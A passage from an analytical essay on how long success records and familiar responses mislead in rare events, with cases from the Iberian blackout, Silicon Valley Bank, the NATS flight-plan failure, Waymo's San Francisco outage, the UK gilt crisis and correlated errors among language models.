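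Red Eléctrica says that load shedding raised the voltage and spread the problem from the south to the northern half of the country. Bialek gives the same account. The expert panel's conclusions are more guarded. ENTSO-E says that load shedding could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature", and its diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive absorption by customers and generators. Albustami and Taha, citing the full report, add that the load-shedding scheme worked correctly at the transmission level, while overvoltages were widespread before and during the disconnections.

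The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but its size is not, because generators disconnecting in the same seconds also raised the voltage. Load shedding slowed the fall in frequency but probably did not decide the outcome. It began at about 12:33:19, when the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and Red Eléctrica considers the collapse unavoidable by then.

The direct-current link to France had a similar problem. It normally behaves like an ordinary line, whose flow responds to conditions at both ends. Holding its flow constant had helped against oscillations, but the link kept exporting 1,000 MW while Spain and Portugal were running out of power. Red Eléctrica denies that the constant flow deprived Spain of the European grid's support, but lists the continued export among the circumstances of the collapse.

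### Silicon Valley Bank

A financial position that protects a bank when interest rates fall can likewise harm it when they rise. For most of the years after 2008, low rates squeezed the income of American banks. A bank could protect itself by buying long-term bonds, which keep paying the same interest when rates fall. Silicon Valley Bank put much of a large inflow of new deposits into such securities. It failed on 10 March 2023, after rates had risen sharply.

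The price of a bond falls when rates rise, by approximately

loss = D × Δr × P

where P is the bond's price, Δr is the rise in rates, and D is its *duration*, a measure of how sensitive its price is to rates. If a bank holds $10 billion of bonds with a duration of five years, a rise of three percentage points costs it about $1.5 billion. It can hedge with a swap, a contract under which it pays a fixed rate and receives one that moves with the market. If the swap gains $0.9 billion from the same rise, the net loss is $0.6 billion. Removing the swap makes the bank $0.9 billion better off if rates fall by three points, and $0.9 billion worse off if they rise by three.

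The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had focused on short-run profits and protection from falling rates, and had removed its hedges against rising rates. Rising rates then reduced both its interest income and the value of its securities. At the same time, technology companies were short of new funding and drew on their deposits, so the bank had to sell securities at a loss. News of the sale helped set off a run.

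Silicon Valley Bank is a weaker example than the blackout of how a good record can mislead, because the bank had plenty of warning. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumptions about the duration of deposits. Assuming that depositors will stay longer at low rates makes the deposits appear to offset more of the loss on bonds, but it doesn't make depositors any less likely to leave.

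Official stress tests gave little protection. The Federal Reserve's test, which estimates whether large banks would have enough capital in a severe recession, would not have covered Silicon Valley Bank until 2024. The severe scenario in the 2022 test also kept short-term interest rates near zero, so passing it would have been little evidence that a bank could withstand a sharp rise. Federal rules did require the bank to run internal liquidity stress tests, which measure whether it could meet withdrawals. The bank failed them and had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis.

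### Responses that carry over

Many practised responses work in emergencies that their designers never foresaw, so these cases do not justify distrusting such responses in general. During the blackout, for example, when Spain's grid fell out of step with France's, relays disconnected the alternating-current lines between them. This kept the collapse from spreading into France, apart from a brief disturbance near the border. Disconnecting a line stops most kinds of electrical disturbance from crossing it, so the response could work whether or not the cause was familiar. But it also cut off the power that Spain was importing over those lines.

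Responses that depend on measuring the threatened quantity also tend to carry over to rare emergencies. An automatic controller can connect a reactor when the voltage is high and disconnect it when the voltage is low, without anyone having to identify the kind of emergency. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices for controlling reactive power switched automatically in quick succession. Voltages briefly went too low and too high, but the grid survived. Such a controller can still fail if it measures voltage in the wrong place or has no reactors left to connect. Load shedding is also automatic, but Spain's scheme responded to frequency, so high voltage could not stop it from disconnecting load.

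Practice also makes people faster. Speed mattered in Spain, where, by EPRI's count, more than a hundred manual switching actions affected the voltage that morning. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel recommended regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers. Drills might have helped operators connect more reactors before 12:32. They could hardly have helped after that, because the panel found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Drills that rehearse only the usual emergency also make people faster at any response that would do harm in a different one.

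### Tracing the response through the rare event

To tell whether a response will carry over to a rare event, one has to trace its effect through that event's failure mechanism. This means identifying the limit that the system is about to cross, then working out whether the response moves the system towards or away from it. Load shedding in a cascade of high-voltage disconnections moves the voltage towards its limit, and removing a hedge before a rise in rates adds to the loss. Opening the lines to France, by contrast, cuts the path by which the collapse would spread.

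Engineers already knew the separate links that led to the blackout, so this need not bring back the extrapolator's circle, even though ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind. They knew that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, which is why Red Eléctrica had opened so many of them. EPRI reports that high voltage had disconnected generators and customers in Spain in earlier years. Comparative process tracing was designed for qualitative questions such as which way an effect runs through such links.

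Knowing the direction of each effect is not always enough, however. Load shedding helped the frequency and harmed the voltage, so judging its net effect requires figures for both. It also matters how long each step takes. Red Eléctrica's operators knew that damping the oscillations would raise the voltage, and they had a remedy, but the voltage rose too quickly for it to work in time. Anyone who reasoned only as far as "we can reconnect the reactors afterwards", without checking how long that would take, would have approved the plan.

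The trace can also miss parts of the system that nobody monitors. In Spain, these included small rooftop solar systems, some of which switched off as the voltage rose, and power plants whose protective relays were set to act too early.

A trace can also go out of date. Suppose a district uses 10 MW and has no solar generation. Disconnecting it relieves the grid of 10 MW of demand. If its residents later install solar generation that produces 14 MW at noon, the district exports 4 MW, and disconnecting it at noon makes the shortage 4 MW worse. Disconnecting it at night still works. The panel recommended that load-shedding schemes take account of such local generation, and Power Magazine mentions relays that do not disconnect a district while it is exporting power.

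## The argument from a long record of success

When people cannot work out how a system would behave in an emergency, they often rely on its record. They assume that a system that has worked millions of times has already faced nearly everything that could break it, so they expect it to work next time too. This argument is attractive when nobody understands how the system works, because it does not require that understanding.

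The argument holds only if future demands come from the same operating conditions as past ones and the record is long enough to support the claim. A thousand successes may be plenty to conclude that a system will probably work tomorrow, but far too few to conclude that it will not fail in the next ten years.

### The flight plan that stopped the system

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned. At NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, a program called FPRSA-R extracts the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers. According to NATS's final report on the failure, the program handled over 15 million plans between September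 2018, when it entered service, and August 2023. It had caused no delays in that time.

At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan complied with international rules. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next.

1. The program found the waypoint where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
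2. It looked for the exit point and came to a waypoint called SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so it did not appear in the airline's original plan, and the program correctly passed over it. It passed over the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the program accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
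4. The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program raised a critical error and disconnected itself, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

A backup took over immediately. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software. It received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

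The backup also had a good record. NATS's chief executive, Martin Rolfe, told MPs that it had taken over successfully four times in five years (House of Commons Transport Committee, *Air traffic control disruption*, 2023). But it was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and broken connections. It offered no protection against an input that the shared software could not handle, which made the incident a common-cause failure.

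Restarting the program did not help either, because the system that fed it kept the unprocessed plan at the head of a queue and sent it again at every reconnection. NATS's engineers did not know the plan was there. They contacted the manufacturer after about four hours, and its staff found a solution within roughly half an hour. Automatic processing resumed shortly before 2:30 p.m.

Meanwhile, staff entered about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with around 800 an hour in a normal busy period. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, which became less accurate as flights changed. Flights over the UK were restricted from 11 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the limit was 30 an hour.

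NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. But airlines cancelled 1,500 flights that day, and the review estimates that the disruption affected over 700,000 people, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. Some did not get home until the end of the week. The review puts the total cost at £75–100 million.

Rolfe told the BBC, "This was a one in 15 million chance" (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *UK air traffic meltdown one in 15 million event*, 2023).

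### What 15 million successes can show

Suppose that every plan has the same chance p of stopping the system, independently of the others. The chance that n plans in a row all go through is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a chance of 5%, and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

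p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* is that n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is at most about 3/n.

For 15 million plans, the limit is 2 failures in 10 million. The system handles about 3 million plans a year, so its clean record was compatible with up to 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. A failure after five years is well within that limit. Anyone who had read the record this way would have had no reason to be astonished, and could have calculated that failures at £75–100 million each might cost £45–60 million a year on average.

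Rolfe's figure makes the failure sound much less likely than that, although it is a reasonable guess at the chance per plan. At 3 million plans a year, a one in 15 million chance would produce a failure about every five years. The guess is also very uncertain, because it rests on one failure. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5 million to one in 290 million. At the higher rate, a system would have a 5% chance of lasting for 15 million plans, and at the lower rate, it would have a 5% chance of failing within the first 15 million.

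The limit of 2 in 10 million is also an average over all plans. The 15 million successes give much less evidence about rarer kinds of plan, as the table shows.

| How often this sort of plan turns up | Expected number in 15 million | 95% upper limit on its chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 150 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 15 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.5 | 78% with two examples, 95% with one |

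The record therefore provides almost no evidence about how the system handles a kind of plan that turns up once in 10 million. There is a 22% chance that the record contains no such plan, in which case the system could fail on all of them without the record showing it.

The record contained no plan with the same combination of features as the Los Angeles plan. NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, both outside UK airspace and on opposite sides of it, and one of them had to be near the exit point. The airline's own plan had to include the earlier waypoint but omit both the later one and the real exit point. Flights from Los Angeles to Paris were routine, but their exact track varied from day to day.

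The system had processed many plans with duplicate waypoints, but none of them had met all six conditions, and a plan that lacked even one condition went through normally. The system's excellent record with duplicates could still easily have looked like the relevant experience. Rolfe told MPs that there had been "probably thousands" of these plans, and later in the same session that they came in "hundreds of times every day", which would make several hundred thousand over five years.

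Somebody could have found the fault before such a plan arrived. NATS's design document included a rule for duplicate waypoints that would have made the program ignore the DVL that came before UK airspace, but the manufacturer's programmers left it out by mistake. Both companies argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this combination, and NATS adds that it is impossible to test every one. Those points are fair, but the Civil Aviation Authority review expected the companies to check the code against the specification, and one invented flight plan designed to need the missing rule would have revealed the omission. The formal tests instead used large volumes of historic and simulated plans, so they had much the same weakness as the service record.

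### How long a record would have to be

One can also ask how long a clean record is likely to last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

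t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. So five good years give even odds of another five.

For the flight-plan system on the morning of 28 August 2023, the formula gives Rolfe's figure of about a 1 in 15 million chance that the next plan would stop it. It also gives about a 17% chance that some plan would stop it within a year. A long record of success may therefore justify great confidence that a system will handle the next demand, but little confidence that it will get through the next year.

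This is discouraging for systems that must almost never fail. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula, a system needs a billion failure-free hours on record before we can give it even odds of running another billion without failure. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

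Repairing each fault as it appears makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A long period of use and repair is therefore good evidence that the faults that cause frequent failures are gone, but the faults that remain are disproportionately those triggered only by rare conditions.

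Testers can sometimes build up a record faster than ordinary use would. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years shrink to about 1.3 years. Flight plans arrive slowly enough for this to help. By the rule of three, testers would need 900 million successes to show that the system would stop at most once a century, or once in 300 million plans. If each test took a tenth of a second, 100 computers could run them all in about ten days. But 900 million plans are 300 years of UK traffic, so the testers would have to invent most of them. They would also have to give every odd combination its true frequency, including combinations nobody had thought of.

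A second team could instead write the backup's software, in the hope that the two versions will not fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs improved reliability in experiments, but much less than they would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail too. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at very low failure rates. Even so, a different program might well have kept British air traffic moving in 2023, because another team would not necessarily have left out the same rule. NATS uses different software in the backup for its radio communications, but says that doing the same for flight plans would be costly and complex.

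A tool that is certain to fail eventually can easily have a clean record. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) set a tool to fail at random at eight different rates to study how language models using it would explain the failures. At the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the tool did not fail once in any of 90 batches of trials. Someone who knew only those results might have thought the tool perfect. Mao had to cause failures deliberately to study what the models did.

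### Driverless mileage

The rule of three also gives the best-known figure in the debate about driverless cars. In 2013, driving in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its operator would need

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this figure in 2016. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compare it with their own results. They also report RAND's figure for showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers, which is nearly 5 billion miles. Telling two similar death rates apart takes many deaths, and a car of that standard would be involved in about 43 over such a distance.

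Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. Its published safety data up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. At the 2013 death rate, average human drivers would be expected to cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance. They would have about a one in four chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence about how often Waymo's cars cause them.

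The same data are much stronger evidence about less extreme crashes. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Human drivers would have had dozens of such crashes, so luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The comparison depends on whether Waymo chose a fair human benchmark, and it applies only to the roads and weather in which the cars drove.

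Waymo was adding about ten million miles a month in mid-2025, so its total has probably since passed RAND's 275 million. But that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the distance needed to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

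Total mileage can't establish how the cars behave in a particular rare situation. Something that happens once in 10 million miles would have come up about 13 times in 127 million. Even if the cars had handled it well every time, the upper limit on their chance of failing would still be about one in five. Most of Waymo's miles also come from cities with little snow, so they are poor evidence about driving on ice. The calculation also treats every mile as a separate trial, but some rare events affect many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 did.

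A record that counted each situation separately would be more informative. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing AI components in safety-related systems, estimates a different failure probability for each situation instead of one for all driving. Separate estimates don't add evidence about icy roads, but they make it clear how little there is, even when the record includes millions of dry miles.

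### Adding other evidence to the record

The calculations so far ignore how the system works inside. Engineers usually know something about that, and Bayesian statistics lets them start from what they know and update it as the record grows. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the conclusion then has to depend mostly on the starting belief. In their example, an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, practically has to believe the system is that reliable before testing starts.

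The belief is also hard to state, because a full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so much detail. An assessor who picks a curve for convenience may make the estimate too optimistic without noticing.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If there have been no deaths, that curve puts all of the remaining 10% on a car that is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving it.

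The calculation is then short. Let p be the human death rate per mile and ε the rate for a car 100 times safer. After n miles without a death,

new odds = old odds × e^(n(p − ε))

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%. Multiplying the odds by the required factor of about 2.1 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

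The saving is justified only to the extent that the starting belief is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a system by established methods. Engineers would also need to know how often systems verified this way had later turned out to contain dangerous faults, and whether the safety system would recognize a rare emergency as a reason to stop.

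A single death can undo the saving in miles. By the formula, the same 90% belief and 186 million miles without a death would support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, but after one death the same claim needs 3.88 billion miles. The assessor never said how much safer than ε the car might be, so the least favourable curve now puts the 90% on an almost perfect car. A death would be almost impossible with such a car, so it counts heavily against the belief.

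Zhao and colleagues also ask what a good record in one city shows about another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe there as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million miles in City B without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in City A, because the assessor had a strong direct belief about City A but knows City B only through the comparison.

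If City A stands for ordinary traffic and City B for a rare condition, this is the common-to-rare inference with a probability attached to Premise 2. Surprisingly, beyond a certain point, more perfect miles in City A increase the number needed in City B. An assessor who is only 80% confident has to allow that City A may be so easy that the car almost never fails there, while City B is dangerous. The longer the perfect record in City A, the better it fits this possibility. This is a worst case, and an assessor who knew more about how the two cities were related could rule some of it out. But a system really could have a perfect record because its usual conditions are easy.

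These methods still assume that conditions stay stable and that each mile or demand is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax the independence assumption by allowing one failure to change the chance of another immediately afterwards.

The record must also include the type of each failure. A safety monitor in a car can fail by stopping a harmless manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log counts failures without recording their type, even calculations meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic. The type can be hard to determine, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without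 braking.

Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on introducing driverless cars in stages. The operator starts with limited use, calculates a lower limit on the chance of completing the next stage without a failure, and expands use as that limit rises. This approach suits a clean record, which is better evidence about the near future than the distant future. It also limits the harm from faults that show up early. But a fault that appears only in conditions that occur once in ten years will probably stay hidden until the fleet has reached its full size.

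## The argument that a system which handles each case can handle many at once

Most records of reliability, including Waymo's mileage, count one case at a time. But some rare events consist entirely of familiar cases that happen together. In a city-wide power cut, for example, several hundred of a driverless taxi company's cars encounter dark traffic lights at the same time. The company's cars have encountered dark traffic lights before, and if they handled each one, it may seem that they can handle many at once.

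Premise 1: The system handles each case of this kind.

Premise 2: The rare event consists of many cases of this kind.

Conclusion: The system will handle the rare event.

The argument holds only if the cases draw on no shared reserve and succeed or fail independently. Torches meet both conditions fairly well. If one torch works in a power cut, a thousand torches in a thousand houses will probably work too, because each has its own battery. By the third night, the argument no longer holds, because the owners all want new batteries from the same shop.

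Suppose each case needs d units of some resource, such as staff time, cash or road space, and R units are available. One case succeeds on its own if d ≤ R, but n cases succeed together only if n × d ≤ R. However many cases succeed separately, they show only that d ≤ R, not that n × d ≤ R.

Cases can also fail together when nothing runs short, as the UK's flight-plan system and its identical backup did.

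### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published the following week, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

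Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

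*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

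The hotline that Waymo provides for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county transport authority's account of a March 2026 hearing. A smaller version of this problem had occurred in the city on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response.

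Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, who thought the cause was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 successful crossings support this view. But most of the evidence about the requests comes from Waymo, which has not published how many its cars sent or how long they waited. The city says it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

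### How the queue grows

In an example with invented numbers, remote staff can clear 600 requests an hour. In a small outage, 150 cars reach dark traffic lights and each sends three requests an hour, for a total of 450 an hour. The staff answer nearly all of them promptly and would do so in every outage of that size.

In a large outage, 800 cars each send three requests an hour, or 2,400 in total. The backlog grows by 2,400 − 600 = 1,800 requests an hour. After one hour, a new request joins the queue behind 1,800 others and waits 1,800 / 600 = 3 hours.

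The limit is 200 cars, which send exactly 600 requests an hour. A company that had been through many outages just below that limit would have seen short waits every time, and would have little evidence of what would happen just above it.

The three-hour wait assumes that cars keep sending requests while they wait. If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, 800 cars cannot have 1,800 requests open. The backlog levels off when the cars still moving send requests only as fast as the staff can clear them. At that point each request takes one hour instead of three, but only 200 cars are moving and the other 600 are stopped in the road. About 380 cars are already stopped after 20 minutes.

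After the service is suspended, the staff still need another hour to release 600 stopped cars in the queue, and longer if those cars meet more dark traffic lights on their way to the depot. This lag could explain why the city's reports peaked after 6 p.m., although the general gridlock could too.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A first doesn't help. Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause, especially if the software treats each car as independent.

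### What changed in 2026

Waymo told the commission in January that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the invented example, cutting requests from three per car an hour to one every two hours would reduce the total to 400, well within what the staff can clear. At the March hearing, Waymo apologized for the disruption and described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first.

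In April, California adopted rules that apply to whole fleets as well as single cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars out of it within two minutes. The department can also limit fleet size. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency provisions.

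Three days later, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Like the torches, each car has its own battery, but a long jam drains many batteries at once, and the cars then need the same recovery crews. The mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

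In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, and Waymo paused its service again. Campbell (2026) describes the storm in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident registry, adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. This was more cautious than its response in December and may have prevented a larger jam. The changes for dark traffic lights may also work as intended, but they do little for a car with a flat battery or a flooded road ahead.

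### The UK gilt crisis

British pension schemes had a similar problem with cash in September 2022. Many of them invest in *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which borrow money to hold extra long-term gilts, the UK government's bonds. The value of these gilts moves roughly in line with the value of the pensions the schemes have promised to pay. An LDI fund keeps a cushion, the amount by which the value of its gilts exceeds its borrowing. When gilt prices fall, the cushion shrinks and the fund's lenders demand more collateral. The fund must then collect money from the pension schemes that invest in it, or sell gilts to repay some of its debt.

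Suppose a fund holds £100 million of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. Gilt prices fall by 30%, so the gilts are worth £70 million and the fund's equity falls from £50 million to £20 million. To get its borrowing back to half of its holdings, the fund sells £30 million of gilts and repays £30 million of debt. If it is the only fund selling, it has no difficulty doing this, because investors normally trade about £12 billion of long-term gilts a day.

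Now suppose that sales by many other funds push prices down a further 10% before this fund can trade. Its gilts are worth £63 million and its cushion is £13 million, so it has to sell £37 million instead of £30 million. The extra sales push prices down again, which leads to more collateral calls. If every £1 billion of forced sales leads to another £0.5 billion, an initial £1 billion of sales grows to £2 billion in total. If it leads to another £1 billion or more, the selling continues until the funds collapse or somebody steps in.

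Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described to Parliament how close the market came to this. On 23 September the government announced a budget that included unfunded tax cuts. Over a few days, the yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, rose by 1.6 percentage points. The largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points, but on two days during the crisis the yield rose by more than 0.35.

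By the evening of 26 September, reports from fund managers implied that funds would have to sell at least £50 billion of gilts, more than four days' normal trading, within a short time. Some funds had already tried to sell and failed. The following evening, managers warned that several funds were likely to owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up in the morning.

On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank was ready to buy £5 billion a day, but it bought only £3.7 billion in total in its first six operations. Such small purchases could hardly have moved the market so far unless fear of forced selling had been holding prices down. The £50 billion estimate is less certain, because it came from managers who needed help, and the Bank stepped in before anyone could learn whether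 they were right.

The Bank expanded its support on 10 and 11 October (Cunliffe, 2022, second letter) and ended its purchases on 14 October (Bank of England, 2023). According to Pensions Expert, the Bank believed the funds had by then built up enough capital to withstand further jumps in yields.

Checking each pension scheme's finances separately could have missed the danger. Higher yields reduce the present value of future pensions, often by more than they reduce the value of a scheme's assets, so a scheme could be better off overall while its LDI fund was running out of cash. Funds that pooled money from many small schemes were in particular trouble because they could not collect more cash from every scheme in time.

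In 2018 the Bank assessed whether some of the largest schemes could meet collateral calls if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. Other tests also went no higher than that. A test at 1.6 points would have been better, but any test that starts from a fixed rise in yields leaves out how much further the funds' own sales would push yields up.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

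Companies often build many AI products on one *base model*, a large trained model that they adapt to different jobs. These products can fail together even if each has all the computing power and staff it needs.

Suppose 1,000 AI agents run on one model, which mishandles one situation in every 100. On an ordinary day the agents face different situations, and about ten of them are failing at any time, almost never more than 25. A team of 25 people can therefore take over when necessary. Then a rare event puts all the agents in the same new situation. If the model is as likely to mishandle this situation as any other, there is a 99% chance that no agent fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is still ten, but if all the agents fail, the team can take over for only 25 of them.

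Using several different models should reduce this risk if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do on two large sets of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
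|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In the HuggingFace results, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

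These figures matter most for a system that runs two models and calls a person when they disagree. If the models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the system misses those cases. Evaluating a backup that takes over when the main model fails also requires knowing how often both models get the same question wrong, whether or not their answers match.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 had each been right on only 70% of questions and had erred independently, their majority would have been right on about 95%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a user without an answer key could not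 tell which model to believe.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. The paper attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test, since good models will agree when the official answer is mistaken. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong options, while real emergencies may not.

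Kim and colleagues got a similar result on a more practical task. They simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job, so their low rankings may have been correct. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected was much less likely to get an interview at any of the other 19 firms than if the models' errors had been independent.

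A backup model's different brand name is weak evidence that it will work when the main model fails. Better evidence would come from running both models on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together. An operator who moves every system to the most accurate model may reduce everyday errors but make the remaining ones more likely to happen in every system at once.

### Reserves, limits, fallbacks and trials

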